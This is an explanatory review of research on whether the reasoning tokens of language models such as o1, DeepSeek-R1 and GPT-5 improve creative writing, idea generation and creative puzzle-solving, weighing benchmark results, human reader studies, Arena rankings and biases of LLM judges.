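# Do reasoning tokens explain how well reasoning models do creative work?

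## What are reasoning tokens, and what are they said to explain?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and other developers soon followed. People usually credit this text for what these models can do in mathematics and programming, saying that it lets a model split a hard problem into easier ones. This explanation applies less obviously to creative work, because a story has no correct answer to work towards, and a request for twenty ideas has no steps that must come in a certain order. Even where a reasoning model does creative work better than an ordinary one, the intermediate text may not be the cause, since the two models usually differ in other ways.

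### How a model comes to write before it answers

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's basic training as learning to predict which words are likely to come next, given the start of a text. To get each new token, the computer runs the text so far through the network once, which is called a forward pass. The text goes through a fixed number of layers, each working on the results of the layer below, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of a few hundred words therefore takes several hundred forward passes.

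The number of layers stays the same however hard the question is. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, treat the forward pass as a circuit of constant depth. A longer input makes the circuit wider, because the network handles more tokens in parallel, but it doesn't increase the number of steps the network can do in sequence. Within a pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare this use of text to working memory, which holds partial results while the work continues.

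A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained these steps by putting a few worked examples into the prompt, eight for most of their arithmetic tests. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Under direct answering, where the model has to answer at once, it gave 27. After seeing an example with the steps written out, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Once the model has written the 3, its next passes only have to do an easy sum. Wei and colleagues offered this decomposition as one reason for the gains they measured, since a problem with more steps gets more text and so more computation. Their results fit the idea fairly well. On the hardest set of word problems the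 largest models more than doubled their scores, while on problems with a single step the gain was very small or negative. Models much below 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, also called weights) did not benefit, and wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense.

A reasoning model needs no worked examples, because its developers train it to write the chain of thought. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of the older trick of asking a model to "think step by step". OpenAI has published little about the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has described its own procedure in detail. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had only been trained to predict text, and gave it a template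 that put the reasoning before the answer. They then trained it by reinforcement learning: the model wrote several attempts at each problem, a program checked each final answer against the correct one, and an algorithm adjusted the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The rewards depended only on the final answer and on keeping to the format, so the reasoning itself could contain anything.

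During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average response grew steadily, until the model was spending hundreds to thousands of tokens on a problem, checking earlier steps and trying other approaches. The word "wait" suddenly became common. Meanwhile, its score on the AIME, an invitational mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses probably grew because attempts that included a check or a second approach more often ended in a correct answer, so training reinforced them. Length alone does not improve accuracy. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that when a small model was rewarded directly for longer responses, its responses grew a great deal but its accuracy hardly changed.

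Reasoning tokens are the tokens in a model's chain of thought, as distinct from those in its final answer. The text they form is called the trace. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per request. Customers pay for these tokens, but OpenAI shows them at most a summary of the trace.

### The explanation, and two results from the same launch

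OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, gives this explanation: "It learns to break down tricky steps into simpler ones." The adjacent sentences say that o1 also learns to correct its mistakes and to change its approach when the current one fails, so decomposition was one of several things the trace was supposed to do. OpenAI's guide now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra, a much stronger model, and still describes reasoning models as "breaking down the prompt and considering multiple approaches".

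The best-known evidence in the announcement came from the AIME. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Decomposition ought to help with problems like these, since each has a single numerical answer and a solution with many dependent steps.

OpenAI also had human trainers compare anonymised answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview to difficult open-ended prompts and vote for the one they liked better. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural language tasks, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model did not suit every use. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies one of those tasks as personal writing, where the raters preferred GPT-4o. Ethan Mollick, who had early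 access, also wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that o1-preview was "not a better writer than GPT-4o".

The two results come from different versions of o1. The raters saw the preview model, which scored about 45% on the AIME rather than 74%, but that was still several times GPT-4o's score. It was much better than GPT-4o at mathematics, yet raters saw no advantage in its personal writing. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning tokens help with any difficult task, but only weak evidence that they do nothing for prose, because OpenAI may simply have put more work into GPT-4o's style. Other judges also disagreed with the raters. The Decoder reported that o1-preview ranked ahead of its competitors on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two models, but warned that the ranking rested on just under 3,000 votes for the model.

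### Five possible causes of a gain

If a reasoning model writes a better story than an ordinary model, one possible cause is that its trace has useful content. The model may have written down an outline, a fact about a character or a note on what to avoid, and then used it in later forward passes. Decomposition is one case of this, where the useful content is the solution to a smaller problem.

Another possible explanation is extra computation. Each token adds a forward pass, whatever the token is, and the extra passes may matter more than the words. Either way, the length of a trace is a poor measure of how many steps a problem takes. McCoy and colleagues, who could count the tokens in o1's traces but not read them, gave it messages in a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. Undoing a shift of 12 places takes as many steps as undoing a shift of 13, yet o1 used far more tokens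 on the shift of 12, which is rarer on the internet, and reached nearly the same accuracy on both.

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, and the model uses the same weights to write both the trace and the final answer. Training might therefore make it a better or worse writer whether or not it writes a trace first. DeepSeek's figures make this a serious possibility. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had trained only on problems with checkable answers, was limited at writing, so Guo and colleagues built its successor, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages. The stage devoted to reasoning raised the AIME score from 59% to 74%. It had little effect on two tests in which an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models) assesses replies to general requests. One score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage, which added training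 on human preferences, barely changed the AIME score but raised both LLM-judged scores, from 62.1 to 87.6 and from 75.6 to 92.3. The model wrote traces before and after that stage, so the presence of traces cannot account for the increase, although their content may have changed as well.

A trace can also help by giving the model room for search and checking. Unlike decomposition, this need not make the problem smaller, because the model tries one whole answer after another and rejects those that fail. Mollick gave o1-preview eight clues from a hard crossword. Claude, an ordinary model, guessed STAR for the first clue and got stuck because it had no way to take the word back. For 108 seconds, o1-preview proposed words and rejected them when the letters clashed. It still failed, because it took the clue "Galaxy cluster" to be about astronomy when the answer was APPS, as on a Samsung Galaxy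 phone. Given that one word, it solved the rest. Search can also happen outside the trace, by generating many attempts and selecting an answer, which can raise scores without improving any single trace. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each AIME problem, o1's score rose from 74% to 83%, and picking from 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

The last candidate explanation is the judge's taste. A story has no answer key, so a higher score may mean only that one model's habits suit the judge. OpenAI's trainers and the voters on Chatbot Arena may simply have had different tastes. LLM judges also have known biases, including one related to text length, which at least one writing benchmark takes steps to correct. Taste could also explain the results of DeepSeek's last training stage, which trained the model to score well with a preference model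 shortly before other language models judged its output.

### What a comparison can isolate

Most published claims about reasoning models compare two different models, as OpenAI did with o1 and GPT-4o. Such a comparison can show which model is better at a task, but it doesn't isolate any of the five causes. OpenAI has not disclosed o1's size, architecture or training data, so we don't know all the ways the two models differ.

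Two models from the same family are a closer match. *CresOWLve* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues, 2026) tested many models on puzzles that call for a creative leap, including two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, one trained to write long traces and one not. Both solved 20.8% of the English puzzles. The researchers had prompted the ordinary version to write out a chain of thought too, so the tie suggests that training for long traces added nothing beyond what prompting for steps already gave. It doesn't show whether writing out steps helps, because both versions did so.

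A same-weights comparison switches one trained model's reasoning on and off, which rules out a difference in weights. In the same study, GPT-5.4 solved 21% of the English puzzles with reasoning off and 53% at medium effort, according to an LLM judge that accepted variant wordings. By exact match with the reference answer, the scores were 9% and 18%. Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning is a key enabler of creative problem-solving, and the GPT-5.4 result is good support for this on puzzles like theirs. But the comparison can't show whether the model gained from the content of its trace, the extra passes or the chance to search, because the switch turns all three on or off together. It may also be unfair to the model without its trace, since a model trained to do its work there may be worse at answering directly than one trained to answer directly. The comparison is also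 getting harder to run. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request to turn reasoning off, so outsiders can only compare less reasoning with more.

To separate content from computation, researchers replace the trace with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. The model still gets extra forward passes but has nothing useful to read. Wei and colleagues tried an early version in 2022, prompting models to print dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. The models did about as well as when they answered directly. In another test, the researchers put the chain of thought after the answer to see whether the examples in the prompt were merely helping the models recall relevant knowledge. That did not improve results either. Both findings favour the content explanation. But the dots were a fairly weak test of computation, because an equation is shorter than a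 full chain of thought and nobody had trained the models to use dots.

The remaining method is to edit the trace, by cutting it short, reordering it or inserting an error, and then have the model answer from the altered text. If the answer changes, it depended on what was edited. He and colleagues did this with open models on mathematics problems. Shuffling the sentences of a trace did no harm, but shuffling its individual tokens did as much harm as erasing it. The order of the sentences must have mattered while the model was working the problem out, but the finished trace makes the answer easy to find, and the final pass only has to pick it out. Editing a finished trace therefore tests how the model uses the text and reveals much less about how the model wrote it. Stories are also harder to test this way because no single line of the trace contains the result, so "the answer changed" needs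 another definition.

None of these methods accounts for the judge's taste. To do that, a study needs either tasks with an answer key or several kinds of judge who do not know which model wrote which text.

### Three kinds of creative task

Results for one kind of creative task do not carry over to another. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) scored models separately on how well their answers met a task's demands and how much the answers varied in meaning. Larger models met the demands better, but their answers were no more varied. The same could well be true of reasoning tokens, and a single average score for "creativity" would hide the difference.

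Divergent tasks have many acceptable answers, and a model is judged on how many it gives and how varied and original they are. A typical task asks for a new feature for a smartwatch for elderly people. The Divergent Association Task, which is more artificial, asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible, and a program scores the list by the average distance in meaning between pairs of words. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution about this test. A simple algorithm that picks distant words one at a time scores 94, while people average 78 and language models 81. The highest-scoring model, GPT-5.4, put the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Each list was varied, but the lists resembled one another. A model whose answers to the same prompt hardly differ has low output diversity.

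Convergent tasks have one correct answer, or a few, and the creative part is finding the connection. In the Remote Associates Test, the solver sees three words, such as *cottage*, *swiss* and *cake*, and has to name a fourth that goes with all of them (*cheese*). The CresOWLve puzzles are harder and come from a Russian television quiz in which six expert players have a minute to agree on an answer. Most of the puzzles require both an obscure fact and an unusual reading of the question. Convergent tasks are the closest to mathematics, since anyone can check the answer and a developer could use them for reinforcement learning. They may also measure little that is specific to creativity. Schapiro and colleagues found that scores on the Remote Associates Test no longer predicted creative writing once they allowed for a model's general ability.

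Long-form writing involves demands of both kinds. In one benchmark, models write a short story that must include given characters, objects and motives. The plot is open, but a reader can check whether the story meets the requirements. A panel of LLM judges answers about 18 questions on each story, some on whether the required elements are properly included and some on the quality of the narrative. On Chatbot Arena, users write their own prompts and vote for the reply they like. Schapiro and colleagues compared both sets of creative writing scores with scores on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was 0.87 for the Arena vote and 0.47 for the story benchmark, so a model that has only become more capable in general is likely to rise much further in the Arena ranking than in the benchmark's.

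## Do reasoning models write better stories?

Reasoning greatly improves models' performance in mathematics, so one way to look for a gain in writing is to test the same models on both. Before trying a new training method, *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a pilot study that tested three pairs of open models on two writing benchmarks and two sets of mathematics problems. In each pair, one model reasons before answering and the other answers directly. All scores are out of 100.

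| Without → with reasoning | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, off → on | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct → Thinking | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 → DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 92.2 → 98.8 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

Only the first row compares the same weights with and without reasoning. For that row, the researchers changed only Qwen3-8B's system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's request. The Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B are separately trained models, and so are the two DeepSeek models. In every row, scores with reasoning are 44 to 49 points higher on the AIME but less than one point higher on either writing benchmark.

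A point means different things in the two halves of the table, though. An AIME score is the share of problems solved, while a writing score is an average mark from a language model, which may use only part of its scale. It is more useful to compare reasoning with other changes that affect the same writing score. On WritingBench, the smaller Qwen3-4B scores 67.4, so doubling the model's size raises the score about seven times as much as switching on reasoning does. Qwen3-8B also had room to improve, since GPT-5 scores 85.9 and Qwen3-8B itself reaches 83.8 after the extra training that is the paper's main subject.

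Differences this small could be noise. Liu and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each mathematics problem but describe no such averaging for writing, and they give no margins of error for the table. Elsewhere in the paper, Qwen3-8B scores 71.8 on HelloBench, below both of its pilot scores, so repeated runs may differ by about as much as reasoning adds. All six writing scores rose, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times if reasoning had no effect and the scores were independent. The scores come from three pairs of models and are not independent, so this is modest evidence that the gain is real.

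Only some of the pilot's tasks also involve writing stories. WritingBench has more than 1,200 tasks in six domains, including business and legal writing, and one task is to write a plan for a shopping centre's anniversary week. HelloBench includes summaries and answers to questions. An average over such tasks could hide a larger gain or a loss in fiction.

The content of the traces matters more for the decomposition explanation. Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the steps in the traces into five types. On WritingBench the models mostly set subgoals, splitting the task into smaller parts. They seldom checked their work or went back to try something else, the two habits that helped most in mathematics. The researchers attribute the small gain to this lack of checking. But the models were also decomposing their writing tasks, at least in the traces, and still gained very little.

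### Sixty pairs of stories and seven readers

Language models gave all the marks in that pilot. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) reports what human readers thought of short stories. An earlier version from September, with the same main title, presents the work as an audit of an LLM judge. Both papers describe the same study, with the same 60 pairs of stories, the same seven readers and the same share of votes in every comparison, so the September paper does not independently confirm the result.

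The researchers, most of them from the University of California, Los Angeles, collected 20 premises. Fifteen came from a Reddit forum for writing prompts and five from Reedsy, a site for authors. In one, a dragon kidnaps a maid by mistake and comes home to find its treasure sorted by origin, colour and value. They took the Reddit premises only from posts newer than the models' training data. Each premise then served for three pairs of stories of about 500 words:

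- DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model and differ mainly in R1's training for reasoning;
- GPT-5 against GPT-4o, with GPT-5 choosing for itself how long to reason (7,846 reasoning tokens on average);
- GPT-5 against GPT-4o again, with GPT-5 set to high effort (11,606 tokens).

That made 120 stories. The readers were undergraduates in English and psychology, picked from 70 applicants. They saw the two stories in each pair side by side, without seeing R1's trace or knowing which model had written which story. For each pair, they chose which story was more authentic, showed more empathy, was more engaging, provoked more emotion and had the more complex narrative, and then which they preferred overall, with no ties allowed. An LLM judge rated the same stories.

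| Overall preference for the reasoning model | Readers' votes | 95% interval, September | 95% interval, November | Pairs won with the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (own choice of effort) over GPT-4o | 60.0% | 52.6–69.5 | 43.4–77.5 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) over GPT-4o | 62.9% | 55.9–72.7 | 45.7–80.8 | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 33.7–50.9 | 27.4–57.5 | 19 of 20 |

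Across the three comparisons, the reasoning models got 232 of 420 votes (55.2%). Readers leaned towards GPT-5 and away from R1. In September, both of GPT-5's intervals lay above 50%, so the researchers could say that readers modestly preferred it. In November, the votes were the same, but no interval lay above 50%.

The wider November intervals are more trustworthy. Each comparison rests on 140 votes. If these were independent, a result of 60% would have an interval of about 52% to 68%, only slightly narrower than the one in the September paper. But the votes come from only seven readers with strong leanings. One chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 37% of the time, so a different seven could easily have produced a different result. When the researchers drew new samples from their readers to see how much the results would vary, 5 of the 18 results (six questions for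 each of three comparisons) were clearly different from an even split. The November intervals also give 5, while the September intervals gave 11.

Those five all favour a reasoning model. Readers found more empathy in GPT-5's stories at both settings, with 69% of the votes each time. R1's stories got 61% of the votes against V3's for provoking emotion, but only 39% for engagement, and they lost overall. Chance alone would produce about one false positive in 18 intervals, so some of these differences are probably real. A reasoning model may write stories that are more moving but that people don't prefer to read.

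The seven readers also agreed with one another barely more often than chance. Any two of them preferred the same story in 52% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The researchers attribute this to taste, noting that each reader's overall votes followed a fairly steady pattern, with some caring most about engagement and others weighing everything. Such patterns could also arise if a reader first picks a favourite and then rates it higher on the other questions. The researchers add that all seven readers agreed on three pairs, two won by a reasoning model and one by V3. This is weak support, since chance would produce about one unanimous verdict in 60 pairs. The comments are better evidence that the readers were paying attention. In the pair that V3 won 7–0, one reader complained that R1's story "takes too long to reach the prompt".

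None of the three comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. R1's extra training changed more than its reasoning, including its style. Its poor result is similar to that of o1-preview, whose personal writing OpenAI's raters did not prefer to GPT-4o's. The two GPT-5 settings share the same weights, and using 50% more reasoning tokens changed the vote by 2.9 points. But the study could reliably detect a difference between two comparisons only if it was at least about 18 points. The study also did not test GPT-5 with reasoning off, because the version it used did not allow that.

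### Why the LLM judge saw something else

The judge in this study picked the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs. It combined five configurations of two Llama models and one Qwen model, and each configuration handled the question it had done best on in earlier tests. The judge scored every story from 1 to 5 on each of the five qualities, and the story with the higher average won the pair.

Comparing the judge's 98% with the readers' 55% slightly exaggerates their disagreement, because the first figure counts pairs and the second counts votes. A judge that scores one side slightly but consistently higher will prefer it in nearly every pair. Here the average advantage was 0.41 points, and only 0.21 for R1 over V3. The disagreement is still real, because in the DeepSeek comparison the judge agreed with the majority of readers on just 6 of the 20 pairs, which is worse than expected from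 choosing at random.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) lists the main faults that earlier research found in LLM judges: they favour answers shown in a certain position, long answers, their own writing, writing by related models, and text they can easily predict. They also agree poorly with professional authors about creative writing.

The design of the psychological depth study rules out some of these faults. The judge scored each story separately, so the order of the stories in a pair could not affect the scores, and none of the judging models had written any of the stories. Length cannot explain the GPT results, because GPT-5's stories won every pair despite being 41 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average. Length might explain the DeepSeek results, because R1's story was longer in all 20 pairs, by 95 words on average.

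The researchers then looked for features of style that went with high marks. Sentence length had the clearest link, with a correlation of −0.70 between it and marks for engagement, so stories with shorter sentences tended to score higher. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. Human readers also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences, so style may explain part of GPT-5's lead with them too. But R1's and V3's sentences are almost the same length, at around ten or eleven words, and the judge still chose R1 nearly every time.

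A preference for familiar text does not fit the evidence either. The researchers measured how surprising each story was to Llama 3.1 70B, the model behind three of the five configurations, and the reasoning model's story was more surprising in all 60 pairs. They also checked each configuration separately, and all five favoured the reasoning models. The cause of the bias is therefore still unknown. Emotional explicitness and polish are plausible candidates, but the researchers could not measure them without using another language model.

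Earlier tests of the judge also used easier material. Its marks correlated at 0.64 with the average human marks for 97 stories, many of them weak, written by people and by models from 2023. This figure is probably too high, since the researchers used the same stories to choose the best configuration for each question. A judge that can tell a bad story from a decent one may still be useless for ranking two decent ones.

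Nik Khah and Bahreini tested the suspicion of a shared taste more directly. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through the stages of their training, and had the model from each stage write very short stories and judge pairs of stories from the other family. Training made the models' own stories more predictable. But when the models were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point, although with only ten prompts the true increase could be as high as about five points for the most unequal pairs. Training did make the judges more easily swayed by the length and order of the stories.

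The wording of the question mattered even more. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested the judges' competence by pairing stories with copies whose words had been shuffled. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but every trained judge failed when asked which was more creative, and one picked the shuffled copy 87% of the time. These models have 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the Llama judges, so larger models may not fail in the same way. The result is still a reason to distrust "creativity" scores from any judge that hasn't been tested on shuffled text.

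Not all LLM judges lean towards reasoning models, either. In the R2-Write pilot, LLM judges gave DeepSeek's reasoning model an advantage of only 0.2 to 0.6 points out of 100. The pilot used different tasks and model versions, but a general bias towards reasoning models should have appeared there too.

### One model, with and without reasoning

Public leaderboards avoid some of these problems because they can list the same model with and without reasoning and collect far more votes than seven readers could cast. On 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the creative writing ranking of Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, with a rating of 1,525. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model in the top fifteen places to appear in both forms. It had a rating of 1,489 with reasoning at high effort and 1,482 without reasoning. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so a seven-point lead means winning about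 51% of the time.

The seven-point difference between the two Opus 4.7 entries is within the likely error. In March 2026, Arena gave a margin of ±6 points for an entry with 13,181 votes and ±18 for one with 1,144. If both Opus 4.7 entries had the smaller margin, the difference between them would be uncertain by about 8 points.

Older models appear both with and without reasoning further down the November ranking. In sixteen such pairs, including Opus 4.7, the entry with reasoning ranks higher nine times and the entry without it seven times. Six of the seven Claude models rank higher with reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 being the exception, while five of the six Chinese models rank higher without it. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, is 117th without reasoning and 132nd with it. Neighbouring entries may be only a point or two apart, so any single pair is weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that the effect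 depends on how a developer trained the model. That would be odd if reasoning tokens helped with stories simply by splitting up the work.

Human voters and LLM judges can also rank the same pair differently. In LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, where language models judge answers to 32 writing prompts, xAI's Grok 4.1 scores 1,722 with reasoning and 1,709 without. On Arena, where people vote, it ranks 85th with reasoning and 80th without. Both gaps are small and the disagreement may be chance, but it goes in the same direction as the one in the psychological depth study.

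Arena's category is a rough measure of fiction. A language model sorts the visitors' prompts into categories. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 88% of the prompts that the newer of two sorting models marked as creative writing belonged there, as judged by a vote among other language models. The category presumably also includes poems, jokes and song lyrics. The visitors have not been trained to look for anything in particular, and their votes may reward an answer's format or how it followed an instruction.

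### How large the effect is

Arena's votes give a fairly narrow range for the effect of reasoning on Opus 4.7. With the smaller margin of error, the version with reasoning would beat the version without it between 50% and 52% of the time. With the larger margin, it would win between 47% and 55% of the time.

These percentages look small partly because readers disagree so much about stories. Even Fable 5.2, the top model, would be expected to win only 56% of its contests against Opus 4.7 with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on closes about a sixth of the gap between the two models, if it closes any. The same-weights result for Qwen3-8B is similarly small, at 0.6 points on a benchmark where a better model can gain more than ten.

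It is fairly certain that reasoning doesn't improve short fiction nearly as much as it improves competition mathematics, where it tripled Qwen3-8B's score. It is much less certain whether reasoning helps fiction slightly or harms it slightly, and the answer probably differs between models. A study would need about 20,000 independent votes to distinguish a true win rate of 51% from an even split, and the psychological depth study had 140 votes for each comparison.

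The biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of long stories. The stories in the psychological depth study had about 500 words, and people seldom use Arena to generate novella-length fiction. A model can keep a 500-word story consistent without much planning. If reasoning helps with fiction by letting a model plan the plot before writing, the benefit should grow with the length of the work, and none of these comparisons would have found it.

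## Do reasoning models have more ideas, or more varied ones?

Reasoning helps models come up with ideas more than it improves the quality of their fiction. People who ask for ideas usually want many different ones, and reasoning nearly doubled the number that one model could list in a session before it repeated itself or stopped making sense. There is much less evidence that reasoning makes answers differ from one session to the next, which matters when thousands of people ask the same model the same question.

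### Counting ideas up to the first failure

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) counts models' ideas with SciAidanBench, a benchmark of 155 open questions from six sciences, such as "Propose an experiment to detect a new fundamental force of nature". For each question, a program repeatedly asks the model for a new idea, with all the earlier ideas in the prompt. An embedding model, which turns a text into numbers that represent its meaning, measures the distance between the new idea and the nearest earlier one. An LLM judge also compares the new idea with the earlier ones and rates how coherently it answers the question, from 0 to 100. The run ends when novelty falls below 0.15 (0 is an exact repeat) or coherence falls below 15. A model's score is the average number of ideas it produces per question before the run ends, with no maximum.

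Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, produced about 18 ideas with reasoning off and 31 to 35 with the same weights and reasoning on.

It is less clear what even more reasoning would add. Claude scored highest with an allowance of 16,000 reasoning tokens, of which it used about 6,000 on average. With allowances of 32,000 and 64,000, it used only about 5,000 and scored slightly lower. Mathur and colleagues conclude that the number of tokens a model uses matters, not its allowance, though the differences in score are small. OpenAI's o3 scored about 25 at low, medium and high effort, which they describe as a plateau. But o3 used nearly the same number of tokens at all three settings, so the experiment hardly tested longer reasoning.

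A model can score high without original ideas, because the program compares each idea only with the model's own earlier ones. Thirty different textbook experiments would score thirty. But the model must be consistent, because a single failure ends the run. If each new idea has the same chance *p* of failing, the expected number of ideas before the first failure is (1 − *p*)/*p*. A score of 18 then corresponds to a failure rate of 5.3%, and a score of 35 to a rate of 2.8%, so avoiding two or three more failures in every hundred ideas would account for the whole gain. In practice the risk of a repeat grows with the list, so the real figures will differ, but the score is bound to be very sensitive to rare failures.

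The same rule may explain why the stronger models produced very many ideas on some questions and few on others, which Mathur and colleagues call bursts of creativity. If runs end at a random first failure, their lengths will vary about this much even when a model is equally inventive on every question.

A trace is well suited to avoiding such slips because the model can draft an idea, compare it with the list and drop it if it is a repeat. This process is search and checking rather than decomposition. Mathur and colleagues offer the same explanation, writing that models can "weed out bad ones" before they commit to a reply.

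Selecting ideas outside the reasoning trace also helped. In one experiment, five strong models each proposed the next idea and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most promising one. This produced longer lists than any single model did, and longer than strong models produced by taking turns. Choosing among several proposals seems to be useful in itself, although the five models together also used more computation.

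### More connections, but no further apart

CREATE, a benchmark by Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), is less sensitive to a single repeated idea, which adds almost nothing to the score but does not end the run. In each of its 931 questions, the model has to find different ways to connect two things, such as the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A valid answer is a chain of facts: Abdul-Jabbar studied at UCLA, UCLA employs the mathematician Terence Tao, and Tao is a member of the academy.

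An LLM judge checks whether every link in the chain is true, and estimates how many people or things could take the same place in it. A link that at most ten could share is worth 5 points, and a link that 5,000 or more could share is worth 1. The whole chain gets the points of its weakest link. The score for a list of chains is

*s* = Σ γ^(*i*−1) × *f*(*i*) × *d*(*i*)

where *f*(*i*) is the value of the *i*-th chain and *d*(*i*) is its distance in meaning from the nearest chain already counted. The factor γ represents the reader's patience. At γ = 0.9, the tenth chain counts for 39% of its value. The program counts the chains in an order that favours the model, so a good idea does not lose points for coming late in the list.

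The score is a fair guide to what people find creative: it correlates at 0.55 with the average ratings of two of the researchers. But when the judge of facts rejected a link as false, it was right only 52% of the time, partly because it did not recognise obscure names. The benchmark may therefore undervalue some of the most unusual connections.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini benefited clearly from more reasoning:

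| Reasoning effort | Tokens generated | True connections | Average distance between connections | Score (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,910 | 4.9 | 0.51 | 7.0 |
| Medium | 6,351 | 7.9 | 0.53 | 8.5 |
| High | 23,370 | 15.3 | 0.51 | 10.2 |

The model found three times as many true connections at high effort as at low effort, but they were no further apart on average, so its ideas were about as varied. The score rose by less than half, even though the model used twelve times as many tokens.

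An answer from the larger GPT-5 shows how a list can grow without becoming much more varied. It gave nineteen connections between Abdul-Jabbar and the academy. Thirteen go through UCLA, mostly to different professors, and the other six go through the Presidential Medal of Freedom.

Wadhwa and colleagues contrast GPT-5-mini with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that scored about 9.1 at every level of effort, and conclude that how much reasoning helps depends on the model. The contrast is weaker than it looks because gpt-oss-120b, like o3, hardly reasoned for longer at higher effort. It generated 4,287 tokens at low effort and 4,484 at high effort. Claude Opus 4.7 used twice as many tokens at its higher setting, and its score rose from 8.7 to 10.0. In these comparisons, scores rose when the models generated more tokens.

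A model can also produce a longer list without reasoning. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers, scored 9.4. When the researchers asked it the same question several times, without showing it the earlier answers, and scored the answers together, it reached 16.0. The number of true connections rose from 6 to nearly 19, and they were slightly further apart. The combined answers took about 3,300 tokens, a seventh of what GPT-5-mini needed at high effort to score 10.2.

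In their traces, reasoning models do sometimes break a problem into parts. Wadhwa and colleagues read traces from several open models and identified four strategies: stating the goal, listing what is known about the starting point, working backwards from the target, and searching from both ends. When asked to connect the actor David Koechner to someone born in Newport Beach, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think wrote down a chain from Koechner to an unnamed co-star, X, who was born there, and noted that it still had to find X. This divided the problem into a simple plan and a search for one person.

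But the search often went badly. In one trace on this question, the model returned to the cast of the film *Anchorman* several times and ended with a set of chains full of placeholders. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think generated about 10,000 tokens per question but considered only about 19 people, places and other entities in its traces. gpt-oss-120b considered about 29 with fewer than half as many tokens. The traces show that models split up the task, but not that this is what lengthens their lists, because the researchers do not link any of the strategies to a higher score.

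### Originality scores and fixation

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?*, tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off, using the C²-Eval benchmark. The model did better with reasoning on in usefulness, originality and surprise, which were all the measures of creativity. This same-weights comparison is encouraging, but the measures make its results hard to interpret.

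On trivia questions and programming tasks, originality is the number of clearly different correct answers among several attempts. Reasoning could raise this score just by making more programs work, because more correct answers give more chances for different ones. Surprise is scored higher when the model is less confident in its correct answers, so it seems to measure low confidence as much as inventiveness. On stories and practical ideas, an LLM judge marks each answer separately and a program averages the marks, so ten nearly identical stories could all get full marks for originality.

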